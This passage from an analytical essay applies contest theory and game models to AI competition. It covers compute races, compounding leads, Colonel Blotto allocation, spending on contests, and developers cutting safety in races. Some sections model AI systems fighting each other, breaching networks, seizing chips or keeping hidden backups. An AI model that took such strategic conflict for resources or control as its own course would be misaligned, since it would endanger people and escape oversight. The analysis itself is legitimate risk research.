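The discussion so far has assumed a fixed ratio of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* considers a ratio that keeps growing because one developer increases its spending exponentially while a second has a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the second developer's effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly. The paper examines whether the difference in their performance eventually disappears.

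If performance has an upper limit, the performance gap between two developers grows for a while and then shrinks to nothing. Both approach the limit, and the one with more compute gets there first.

If performance has no upper limit, the answer depends on how fast it grows with compute, C. The dividing line between a widening performance gap and a narrowing one is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose two developers each start with one unit of effective compute, which grows fourfold a year for the poorer one and sixteenfold for the richer one. After t years they have 4^t and 16^t units. The logarithms are t·log 4 and t·log 16, so the richer developer's is always twice the poorer's. Taking the logarithm again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference of log 2, or about 0.69.

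A measure that grows like log log C therefore keeps a constant gap between the two developers. For measures that grow smoothly enough, the gap closes if they grow more slowly than log log C, and otherwise it persists or widens. Log log C grows so slowly that going from a million units of compute to a trillion adds only 0.69. Almost any unbounded measure in use, including Elo ratings and the length of tasks an AI model can complete, grows faster than log log C.

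The same skill can have both kinds of measure. In chess, rich and poor developers' programs now beat humans at about the same rate, because even cheap programs win. But playing strength may still be rising, and with it the richer developer's advantage over other programs. Similarly, raising the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.9 percent is a gain of less than one percentage point, but if a task fails at the first mistake, it increases the length of task that a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to about 690.

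Suppose the two developers above have a playing strength that grows as the square root of their effective compute. Both start with a strength of 1. They also face an opponent whose strength stays at 10, such as a human institution that doesn't improve.

| Year | Poorer developer beats fixed opponent | Richer developer beats fixed opponent | Richer developer's odds against poorer one |
|---|---|---|---|
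| 1 | 17% | 29% | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 44% | 86% | 8 to 1 |
| 5 | 76% | 99% | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | 99% | over 99.99% | 1,024 to 1 |

By year 10 the two developers are almost equally dangerous to the fixed opponent, but the poorer one has almost no chance against the richer one. If r is above zero and the ratio of their compute keeps growing, the richer developer's odds of beating the poorer one grow without limit.

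*Two AI Metrics Diverged* says that its theorem doesn't directly cover contests between developers, because the outcome of a contest depends on what both sides can do. It adds that some dangerous abilities, such as reliably automating a phishing campaign or reproducing a software vulnerability, matter mainly once a model crosses a threshold. Export controls can only delay a rival from reaching that threshold. Other abilities, such as attacking more targets or adapting faster to an active defender, may have no limit, and for these the advantage from a lead in compute could last.

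The odds would stop growing if the conflict had a ceiling on performance, as Hex does at perfect play, or if the richer side could no longer raise its spending faster than its rival does.

That limit may not be far off for companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and keep outgrowing the total at that rate, they will have about 80 percent within five years, and then they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. The ratio between countries could keep growing for longer. Epoch AI expects China's main chipmaker, Huawei, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says the figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips.

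### When both sides grow

If rivals grow at the same rate, only the difference form's forecast changes, and faster growth makes it change sooner. In the table, two sides start with 60 and 40 units of compute, and both quadruple their compute each year. The ratio form has r = 1, which gives the larger side a 60 percent chance of winning, and the difference form starts from the same chance.

| Year | Compute | Ratio | Gap | Larger side wins, ratio form | Larger side wins, difference form |
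|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 against 40 | 1.5 | 20 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 240 against 160 | 1.5 | 80 | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 960 against 640 | 1.5 | 320 | 60% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 3,840 against 2,560 | 1.5 | 1,280 | 60% | almost 100% |

The smaller side loses nothing by waiting under the ratio form, but under the difference form its chance of winning falls almost to zero within two years, so it has a strong reason to fight or make a deal now.

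The two forms can even give opposite answers about which side benefits from delay. Suppose one side has 90 units of compute and triples it each year, while the other has 10 units and quadruples it. The ratio of the larger side's compute to the smaller side's falls from the start, but the gap grows from 80 units to about 33,000 over seven years, before the smaller side overtakes in the eighth. Under the ratio form with r = 1, the smaller side's chance of winning rises steadily, from 10 percent at the start to 21 percent after three years and 45 percent after seven. Under the difference form, it has almost no chance for seven years and is then almost certain to win in the eighth.

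This sudden reversal is hard to believe, and the results from games and battles also favour the ratio form. So if a rival's lead in chips seems to be growing, it matters whether the ratio is growing or only the gap.

### When an early lead compounds

These examples take the growth rates as given, but a lead may affect how fast each side grows. Sytsma's model of two economic blocs allows for this. It measures the leader's advantage in AI quality, use and hardware as differences of logarithms, so each gap represents a ratio between the blocs.

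The core of the model is a pair of equations. If q is the gap in quality and u is the gap in use, then once any initial head start has faded,

dq/dt = λ₁·q + β·u and du/dt = ρ·q + λ₂·u.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ describe how each gap changes on its own, and they are negative when the follower catches up by imitation. A bloc learns from running AI systems, so β measures how much wider use improves quality, while ρ measures how much better quality encourages wider use. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, a lead erodes when λ₁·λ₂ > β·ρ and compounds when λ₁·λ₂ < β·ρ.

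Suppose the leader is 1.5 times as far along in both quality and use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so each gap on its own would halve in three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead shrinks from 1.5 to 1.16 in ten years. If both are 0.3, it grows to 3.0. Sytsma calls the second kind of case a decisive economic advantage, because a modest lead turns into dominance without further luck or effort.

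A lead can compound in two other ways. AI may speed up its own improvement, which makes λ₁ positive, so that a lead in quality grows by itself. Or the leader may spend its extra income on hardware, which lets it use AI more widely, learn more and earn more. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it can later protect the leader if the follower can't afford to match its investment.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the blocs converged. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the lead compounded in principle, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

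These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma drew from, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five in eight simulations assumed that a lead in quality reinforces itself. Those simulations produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. By my count of the draws, roughly 78 percent of them ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI speeds up its own improvement.

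Self-improving AI makes it harder to limit the leader's advantage over the follower. Sytsma tested a package of measures, including tight controls on advanced chips, that started when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6 percent of those with it. Acting earlier helped in both sets of cases.

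The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. It also has no ceiling. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some gaps that grow forever in the model would instead become large but limited. A lead in income also doesn't guarantee victory. If each side committed resources in proportion to its income, a 100-fold lead would give a 99 percent chance of winning at r = 1 and 94 percent at r = 0.6.

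### Will AI research widen a small lead?

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on self-improvement from late 2026. It reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. They now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

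The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Forecasts based on such estimates can also change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved.

Whether a speed-up widens a lead depends on who gets it. If a leader is three months ahead when AI begins to make its research 1.7 times as fast, and the follower gets no speed-up, then a year later the leader is ahead by more than eleven months of ordinary progress. If the follower gets the same speed-up three months after the leader, the lead settles at about five months of ordinary progress, although it is still three months on the calendar.

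Sytsma's model gives another way to estimate the effect. It assumes that half of all software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's AI, and that a quarter of any speed-up remains as an advantage after rivals have imitated what they can. No one has measured that quarter. If we treat the 1.7 as a speed-up of software progress that only the leader gets, λ₁ is about 0.12. A lead of 1.5 to 1 in quality would then grow to 2.25 to 1 in just under six years, even without the other feedbacks.

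Anthropic argues that the advantage will last, because discovering better algorithms takes compute. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and, as AI takes over the research, more AI researchers. If algorithmic efficiency grows as a developer's own compute to the power c, then effective compute, which is compute times algorithmic efficiency, grows as compute to the power 1 + c, and r becomes ab(1 + c). If r were 0.6 without this effect and c were 0.5, r would rise to 0.9, and the weaker side's chance of winning a 90–10 conflict would fall from 21 to 12 percent.

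The leaks that Dotterrer and the AI Futures Project describe counteract this effect. If every discovery reached the follower immediately, both sides would have the same algorithms and r would go back to 0.6. Developers could try to keep their discoveries secret, but the AI Futures Project expects strict secrecy to slow research down, for instance because many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base. AI researchers would not quit, so secrecy may slow research less as they replace human researchers.

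## What changes when a conflict has many fronts or rounds?

The formulas so far describe a single contest. A conflict between AI systems would more likely consist of many contests, such as a long series of intrusions or simultaneous attacks on hundreds of networks. If the side that wins most of the contests wins the conflict, and luck in one does not affect the others, a small advantage in each contest becomes a large one overall. The advantage grows much less if the contests are linked, or if the parties can hold back resources or hide where they put them. If one side has to win every contest, its chance of winning the conflict falls as the number of contests grows.

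### How repetition amplifies an advantage

Suppose two sides fight 99 battles, and whoever wins at least 50 wins the war. If the larger side has a 60 percent chance in each battle, it wins about 59 on average, with a standard deviation of about five. It therefore rarely falls below 50, and wins the war about 98 percent of the time.

The table gives the larger side's chance of winning a majority when resources are split 60–40. The value r = 0.6 is typical of the experiments with games.

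| Number of battles | r = 0.6 in each battle | r = 1 in each battle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 60% |
| 3 | 59% | 65% |
| 9 | 65% | 73% |
| 25 | 73% | 85% |
| 99 | 89% | 98% |

A single contest would need an r of about 5 or 9 to favour the larger side as strongly as the bottom row does. A war can therefore have a high r even when r is modest in each battle.

*Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) explains that extra battles reduce the noise in the overall result, because the luck in each battle is independent. When the sides are nearly equal, r for the war equals r for each battle times the number of battles times the chance that any one battle is pivotal, meaning that the others split evenly. With 99 battles that chance is about 8 percent, so r for the war is about eight times r for each battle. Quadrupling the number of battles would roughly double r for the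 war again.

These figures assume the ratio form, in which a 60–40 split spread evenly over 99 fronts is still 3 to 2 on every front. In the difference form, the gap of 20 units would be only a fifth of a unit on each front, and the larger side would win a majority of fronts only 51 percent of the time. If the battles came one after another and both sides could reuse all their resources, the gap would stay at 20 units, and the larger side would have a 98 percent chance of winning a majority of battles under either form.

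When r is 1 or less, spreading resources evenly across battles is the best reply to an opponent who does the same, as Kuang and Lu (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*. When r is higher, a weaker side may do better by giving up some battles. Suppose the 60–40 pair fights three battles and the larger side puts 20 units into each. At r = 1, the smaller side wins a majority of the battles 35 percent of the time if it spreads evenly, but 25 percent if it puts 20 units into each of two battles and abandons the third. At r = 2, it wins a majority 23 percent of the time by spreading evenly and still 25 percent by concentrating.

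### When repetition matters less

If all 99 battles depend on the same piece of luck, such as whether the software that every copy of an AI runs has a flaw, the larger side's chance of winning falls back to 60 percent. If the battles fall into nine groups of 11, and every battle in a group goes the same way, its chance is 73 percent, the same as for nine independent battles.

A single battle may also decide the whole war. Suppose each battle has a 1 percent chance of ending the war in favour of its winner, and if none does, the side that won more battles wins. A larger side with a 60 percent chance of winning each battle then wins the war 74 percent of the time, instead of the 98 percent it would if no single battle could be decisive. If each battle has a 10 percent chance of ending the war, the larger side's chance falls to 60 percent, because a decisive battle will almost certainly happen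 before all the battles are fought.

Losses can carry forward too. *Blotto Games with Costly Winnings* studies a game in which winning a battle lowers a side's chance of winning later ones. Suppose the sides start with 60 and 40 units, r is 1, and the winner of each battle loses half its remaining forces. The larger side then wins the majority of 99 battles only 69 percent of the time, because each victory weakens the winner and keeps the count close.

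If each battle instead halves the loser's forces, the larger side again wins 69 percent of the time, but for a different reason. Whoever wins the first few battles is soon so far ahead that the later battles hardly matter. A conflict in which AI systems seize each other's chips would be closer to this case.

The larger side's advantage also depends on the rule for winning. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, examine rules that give one side the whole prize only if it wins by a sufficient margin, and otherwise split the prize equally. Two AI systems might face such a rule if a narrow result led them to settle on equal terms. If either side needs 66 of the 99 battles to win outright, the larger side does so about 10 percent of the time and the smaller side almost never does, so the larger side's average share of the prize is only 55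 percent.

### The Colonel Blotto game

In the 99-battle example, a side loses nothing if its opponent knows how it has divided its resources. Secrecy matters much more when the larger force in each battle is certain to win. The standard model of this case is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Each side divides a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's division. The larger force on each battlefield wins it, and each side tries to win as many as it can.

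Both sides have to randomise how they divide their resources across fronts, because an opponent can beat any division it can predict. If each side has 30 units for three fields, a division of 10, 10 and 10 loses two fields to 15, 15 and 0, which loses two fields to 0, 16 and 14. A side doesn't need to randomise if it can match its opponent's entire force on every field. With a 90–10 split and nine fields, the larger side can put 10 units on each and, if it wins ties, lose none.

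Brian Roberson solved the game in 2006 for unequal forces and any number of equally valuable fields, provided there are at least three. His simplest result, as Kovenock and Roberson summarise it, applies when the weaker side has more than 2/n of the stronger side's force, where n is the number of fields. The stronger side's force on each field is then equally likely to be any amount from zero to twice its average. A weaker side with half as many units leaves each field empty half the time and otherwise draws its force from the same range as its opponent. On average, it therefore wins half the fields it contests, which is a quarter of all the fields. In general, a weaker side with B units against A wins a fraction B/(2A) of the fields on average.

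In 1958, Friedman analysed a version in which a lottery with r = 1 decides each field. Each side does best to divide its force in proportion to the fields' values and doesn't need to randomise. On average, it wins a fraction of the total value equal to its share of the resources. The table compares the weaker side's results in the two versions.

| Split of forces | Fewest fields for Roberson's formula | Larger force takes each field | Lottery decides each field |
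|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 4 | 33% | 40% |
| 2 to 1 | 5 | 25% | 33% |
| 90–10 | 19 | 5.6% | 10% |

In the Blotto game, the side that commits more resources to a field wins it, so r is in effect infinite within a single field. Across all the fields, however, a ratio form would match the average division of wins with an r of only about 1.7 when resources are split 60–40, and 1.3 when they are split 90–10. Hidden, random allocations act like luck and can keep the weaker side from losing everything. Having more fields also helps the weaker side, up to a point. With a 90–10 split, it wins nothing if there are nine fields or fewer, but if there are at least 19, it wins an average of one field in 18.

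The General Lotto game, a close relative, requires each side to stay within its budget only on average. The formula B/(2A) then holds for any number of fields and any values. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, it approximates the Blotto game well from about ten fields. The same survey gives a formula for the value of secrecy. A side with 60 units against 40 takes two thirds of the total value if it hides its allocation, but only one third if it must commit everything publicly in advance, because its opponent can then put just enough to win into fields worth two thirds of the total and ignore the rest.

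Exact solutions are harder to find when forces come in whole units or fields differ in value. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, derives formulas for whole units that cover a contest of 60 units against 40 on ten fields, but not one of 90 against 10. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) deals with unequal budgets and fields of different value, and warns against treating a divisible resource as if it came in units. In one two-field game, if both players follow an exact equilibrium for whole units, one of them can gain a twelfth of the total value by switching to an amount that falls between whole units, however small the units are.

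Approximate solutions are easier to find when there are many fields. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019) proposes drawing a random amount for each field independently, then scaling the amounts to fit the budget. As the number of fields grows, the most either side could gain by abandoning this method becomes negligible. So a party with hundreds of networks to attack or defend could play nearly optimally without solving the game exactly.

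Different parties can also defend different fronts. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which two parties defend separate fronts against a common opponent, and one of them can gain by publicly giving resources to the other. Suppose they have 10 and 40 units, the opponent has 25, and the fronts are equally valuable. Under the General Lotto formula, the opponent's best division is 20 units against the weaker party and 5 against the stronger one. The two parties then keep 25 and 94 percent of the value of their fronts. If the stronger party gives away 8 units, the opponent's best division becomes 24 and 1, and the parties keep 37.5 and 98 percent. The donor gains because its gift leads the opponent to move 4 units from the donor's front to the other one.

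### When the parties choose how much to commit

In these games, unused resources have no value, so both sides commit everything. Kuang and Lu instead let each side choose its total effort, which is costly. A ratio-form contest with r of 1 or less decides each battle, and the side that wins a majority of the battles wins the prize. One side may have a higher cost per unit of effort.

At r = 1, with seven or more battles, neither side can settle on a fixed effort. With seven battles and equal costs, the only fixed effort that could be an equilibrium would cost each side 35/64 of the prize, more than the half it could expect to win. Both sides therefore randomise their effort, and the side with higher costs sometimes stays out. If its costs are twice its opponent's, it stays out half the time. When it takes part, it draws its effort from the same distribution as its opponent, so it wins half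 the wars it enters and a quarter of all wars.

That fraction is the same as in the Blotto game, and it does not change between seven battles and 99. If the two sides had committed resources at a ratio of 2 to 1, the weaker side would have won the 99-battle war about one time in 3,000. Repetition therefore amplifies an advantage most when the stakes are high enough that both sides commit everything they have.

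Other winning rules can also make fixed efforts unstable. Fan and colleagues prove that a stable pair of fixed efforts exists for every rule in their class and every difference in costs only if r is at most 1/k, where k is half the number of battles, rounded up. For 99 battles, k is 50 and the limit is 0.02. Above that limit, a side with high enough costs would rather withdraw from a majority contest than make the effort given by the formula.

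### Winning by a set lead

Some wars end when one side gets far enough ahead, however many battles that takes. *Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner, 2012) models such a war as a tug-of-war, which a side wins once it has won a set number more battles than its opponent.

Each battle is an all-pay auction between two fighters, one from each side, and the greater effective effort wins. Each fighter knows how much they value victory, but not how much their opponent does. A side's strength is the effectiveness of its effort multiplied by the highest value that any of its fighters might place on victory. Häfner finds that, in equilibrium, a side's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the combined strength. This is the ratio form with r = 1, but the randomness comes from not knowing how motivated the next fighters will be, rather than from luck in the battle itself.

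The result for the whole war follows by comparing mirror images. Suppose the larger side wins each battle with probability p and the smaller side with probability q, and victory requires a lead of n battles. For every sequence of battles that gives the larger side the war, there is a mirror sequence that gives it to the smaller side. The larger side's sequence contains n more of its own victories than defeats, so it is (p/q)^n times as likely as its mirror image. The odds of winning the war are therefore (p/q)^n, and the chance is

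p^n / (p^n + q^n).

A war fought as a chain of all-pay battles follows the ratio form, with r equal to the lead in battles that a side needs to win the war. With resources split 60–40, the larger side wins 77 percent of wars that require a lead of three and 98 percent of those that require a lead of ten. Those wars last about eight and 48 battles on average. If r in each battle is not 1, r for the war is the battle's r multiplied by the required lead. With Hwang's estimate of 0.7 for European battles and a required lead of five, r for the war would be 3.5, and a side with 60 percent of the soldiers would win the war 81 percent of the time.

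The formula requires the odds in each battle to stay the same whatever the score. In Häfner's model they do, because both sides always have the same fraction of the prize at stake in the next battle, so they raise or lower their efforts together. They fight hardest when the favourite is close to losing the war. But in the model, new fighters are chosen at random for each battle and losses don't accumulate. If a side lost some of its data centres in a defeat, its odds in later battles would worsen and the simple formula would no longer hold.

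### Defending many systems when one breach is enough

Suppose an AI system defends ten separate computer networks against a rival AI that needs to breach only one. The defender has 90 percent of their combined compute. If a lottery with r = 1 decides each attack independently, both sides do best by spreading their compute evenly across the networks. The defender then has a 90 percent chance of holding any one network, but only about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of holding all ten.

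The best strategies are different if the larger force on a network is certain to win. The attacker should put everything into one network chosen at random, while the defender should put the same randomly drawn amount into every network. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that in a General Lotto game, the defender does as well as it would in a single contest against a rival with ten times the attacker's compute. Here that is 90 units against 100, which gives the defender a 45 percent chance of holding all ten networks.

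The table gives the defender's chance of preventing any breach.

| Networks | 90–10, lottery | 90–10, larger force wins | 60–40, lottery | 60–40, larger force wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94% | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% | 8% | 15% |
| 10 | 35% | 45% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 4.5% | almost 0% | 0.75% |

When the larger force is certain to win, the defender needs ten times the attacker's compute, or 91 percent of the total, for an even chance of protecting ten networks. With 100 networks, it needs 99 percent.

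These calculations assume that compute spent on one network does nothing for the others. Kovenock and Roberson also consider investments that strengthen every field at once. A software patch can work this way, since copying it takes almost no work. If everything the defender did protected all ten networks equally, its chance of winning at a 90–10 split would rise from 45 percent to 94 percent, the same as for a single network. But networks that can all use the same patches may also have the same flaws.

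Backups change what the attacker must do to win. If the defender keeps a second set of ten networks that can do the same job, the attacker has to breach at least one network in each set. If both sides spread their compute evenly over all 20 networks and a lottery with r = 1 decides each attack, the defender keeps at least one complete set 58 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent without the backup.

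## How much do rivals spend to win, and how much of the prize is left?

Two equal rivals in Tullock's lottery together spend half the prize's value, although each is as likely to win as if neither had spent anything. Dissipation is the fraction of the prize's value that rivals spend trying to win it. It rises with the decisiveness parameter r and with the number of rivals, and it can reach 100 percent. If one rival values the prize much more than the other does, the other may spend little or nothing, and under some rules both sides prefer peace. AI developers in a race can also give up safety to get ahead, which puts the prize itself at risk.

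### Equal rivals in the ratio form

Suppose n rivals each value a prize at V, keep whatever they do not commit, and win according to the ratio form. If one rival spends x and each of the others spends y, its expected gain is

V·x^r / (x^r + (n − 1)·y^r) − x.

A rival should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. When everyone spends the same amount x, one more unit adds r(n − 1)V / (n²x). Setting this equal to 1 gives x = r(n − 1)V / n², so the n rivals together spend a fraction

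r(n − 1)/n

of the prize's value. The table shows this fraction for several values of r, including 0.6, as in most of the games, and 1.25, as in Hex. A dash means that the formula would give more than 100 percent.

| Rivals | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 67% | 83% | – |
| 10 | 54% | 90% | – | – |

Rivals waste less of the prize when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) points out that such a contest is equivalent to one with a lower r. If the cost of effort grows as its square, a lottery with r = 1 behaves like a contest with r = 0.5. Two rivals together then spend a quarter of the prize, and even a very large number of them spend only half.

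The formula also assumes that every rival has enough resources to commit the equilibrium amount. In the earlier example of a 90–10 pair, each side committed 5 units to a prize worth 20. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze larger prizes. When a quarter of the prize's value exceeds the poorer side's resources, the poorer side commits everything it has. For a prize worth 160, the poorer side commits its 10 units, and the richer side commits 30 and has a 75 percent chance of winning. The richer side commits all 90 of its units, and wins 90 percent of the time, only when the prize is worth at least 1,000.

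Even at r = 1, a side's chance of winning matches its share of total resources only if the prize is worth at least the two sides' combined resources divided by the smaller side's share. That is 2.5 times their combined resources at a 60–40 split and ten times at 90–10. Survival or lasting control over the world might well be worth that much, but a single contract or stolen file would not.

### Why rivals randomise when r is high

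For two rivals, the formula stops working when r is above 2. At r = 3, following it would mean that each spends three quarters of the prize's value for an even chance of winning. Each would lose on average, and would do better by spending nothing. But if one side drops out, the other needs to spend only a token amount, and the first could then win by spending little. No pair of fixed amounts is stable, so the rivals have to make their spending unpredictable.

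The simplest case is the all-pay auction, where the higher spender always wins and both sides lose what they spend. Each of two equal rivals picks its spending at random, with every amount from zero to the prize's value, V, equally likely. Against such an opponent, spending x wins with probability x/V. The expected winnings are therefore x, the same as the amount spent, so no amount in that range is better than any other. Each side spends V/2 on average, so together they spend the prize's full value on average. In any one contest, their total can be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2V.

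For any finite r above 2, average spending still cannot exceed the value of the prize, because no rival would take part if it expected a loss. With more rivals, the formula fails at lower values of r, above 1.5 for three rivals and above about 1.11 for ten. Some rivals may then stay out. At r = 1.5, three rivals who each spend a third of the prize's value together spend all of it, and a fourth could only lose by joining.

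### When one side values the prize more

Now suppose the prize is worth 400 units to one side and 100 to the other. The same calculations apply if both value it at 100 but the stronger side pays a quarter as much per unit of effort, perhaps because its compute is cheaper.

In the ratio form with r = 1, each side spends in proportion to how much it values the prize. The stronger side spends 64 units and the weaker side 16, so the stronger side wins 80 percent of the time.

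In the all-pay auction, neither side has reason to spend more than 100. The stronger side picks an amount at random between zero and 100, with every amount equally likely, so it spends 50 on average. The weaker side stays out three quarters of the time and otherwise picks an amount the same way, so it spends 12.5 on average. It wins half the contests it enters, or 12.5 percent of all contests.

Hirshleifer worked out the same example for the difference form with k = 0.04. The stronger side spends 65.8 units, the weaker side spends nothing, and the stronger side wins 93 percent of the time. The table compares the three rules. A side's net gain is its expected winnings minus its spending.

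| Rule | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends | Stronger side wins | Stronger side's net gain | Weaker side's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, r = 1 | 64 | 16 | 80% | 256 | 4 |
| All-pay auction | 50 on average | 12.5 on average | 87.5% | 300 | 0 |
| Difference form, k = 0.04 | 65.8 | 0 | 93.3% | 307.4 | 6.7 |

A more decisive contest is not always more wasteful. If both sides value the prize at 100, they spend a total of 100 in the all-pay auction and 50 in the lottery. If one side values it at 400 and the other at 100, they spend 62.5 in the auction and 80 in the lottery, because the weaker side usually doesn't compete in the auction. The difference form leaves both sides better off than the auction or the lottery does, even though the weaker side hardly ever wins.

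### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Peace cannot last in the ratio form. If both sides spend nothing and share the prize equally, either can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent by spending any amount at all. Submission by the weaker side cannot last either, because the stronger side would then cut its own spending almost to zero, and the weaker side could win by spending slightly more.

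The difference form allows both because the first unit of spending has only a limited effect. When the sides are level, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by k/4. If that unit costs more than it brings in, neither side starts to fight, so peace holds as long as both value the prize at 4/k or less. With k = 0.04, the limit is 100. In the example above, the stronger side values the prize at far more than 100, but the weaker side values it at exactly 100 and so can never gain by spending.

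Peace is possible when the first unit a side spends has little effect on its chance of winning. This can happen under the ratio form, which the earlier evidence from games and battles favours, if both sides have headstarts. If r = 1 and each side starts with ten free lottery tickets, the first unit raises its chance by 2.5 percentage points, and peace holds for prizes worth up to 40 units. Two AI systems that each have some protection without spending anything, such as hidden backups, might therefore leave each other alone if the prize is small enough.

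Hirshleifer could not say what happens when both sides value the prize above the limit and their valuations are fairly close. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, solved these cases for the difference form and several related rules. He proved that there is always exactly one equilibrium, and that it takes one of four forms:

- In peace, neither side spends anything.
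- In submission, only the stronger side spends.
- In insurgency, the stronger side always spends the same amount, while the weaker side usually spends nothing but sometimes attacks with more than the stronger side has committed.
- In war, both sides choose their spending at random.

For example, if k = 0.04 and the prize is worth 500 to one side and 150 to the other, Ewerhart's equations give an insurgency. The stronger side always spends about 79 units. The weaker side spends nothing 91 percent of the time and about 112 units the rest of the time. It wins 79 percent of the contests in which it spends anything, but only 11 percent overall.

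Technology that makes fighting cheaper for both sides has the same effect as making the prize more valuable to both, and can turn peace into war. If it makes fighting cheaper only for the weaker side, submission can turn into insurgency and then war. Technology that makes it less certain who would win can turn war into peace. Ewerhart concludes that better weapons usually encourage conflict, though a large advance by one side can also force the other to submit. In this model, falling compute prices would make fighting between AI systems more attractive, unless luck also came to matter more.

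### Spending in long contests

When a conflict has several battles, the amount each side spends depends on who is ahead. Suppose two equal rivals fight a best-of-three contest, with r = 1 in each battle. If they are level after two battles, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on the last one and expects a net gain of a quarter. A side that has won the first battle gains three quarters of the prize's value by winning the second, because it gets the whole prize instead of an expected quarter. The other side gains only a quarter by winning the second battle, because that forces a third. The leader therefore spends three times as much as its rival on the second battle and wins it 75 percent of the time.

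Over the whole contest, the rivals spend an average of 64 percent of the prize's value, compared with 50 percent in a single battle. A longer contest gives them more chances to spend, but an early defeat discourages the loser, which lets the winner spend less.

In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined whether rivals spend the full value of the prize when a contest becomes extremely long. They assumed two equal rivals and, in the ratio form, an r of at most 1 in each battle. In a best-of-many contest or a tug-of-war, some of the prize is always left, however many victories the rules require. In both, the order of past victories makes no difference, so an early win helps its winner for the rest of the contest, and once one side is far enough ahead, the other practically gives up.

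Rivals' combined spending approaches 100 percent of the prize's value when any lead is likely to disappear. This happens, for example, when a side must win many battles in a row, because a single defeat erases its progress. Even when two wins in a row are enough, rivals spend 68 percent of the prize's value at r = 1, slightly more than in the best-of-three contest. They also spend almost all of its value in a long tug-of-war with random resets.

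Deng and colleagues apply this to industries in which new technology keeps reopening the competition. Nokia led in simple mobile phones and Kodak in film, but smartphones and digital cameras gave challengers another chance. AI may be similar if new training methods regularly cancel out old advantages. If a lead compounds instead, as in Sytsma's simulations of self-improving AI, both rivals have more reason to spend heavily at the start. The follower then has less reason to keep spending once it is well behind.

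### Races in which developers spend safety

Developers can also compete by taking less care. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from zero to μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

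The teams in effect bid by giving up safety. In an all-pay auction, losers also pay their bids. Here, only the winning team's cuts to safety create a risk, because nobody uses the losers' AI, and that risk falls on everyone.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s·e more to it than a rival's win, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The gain and the cost are equal when

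s = μ/(en),

or all teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose one fifth, which makes it 80 percent. At e = 1 the chance of disaster is also the average fraction of the prize that the race destroys.

Armstrong and colleagues give similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1. With these values, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning safety altogether.

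| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

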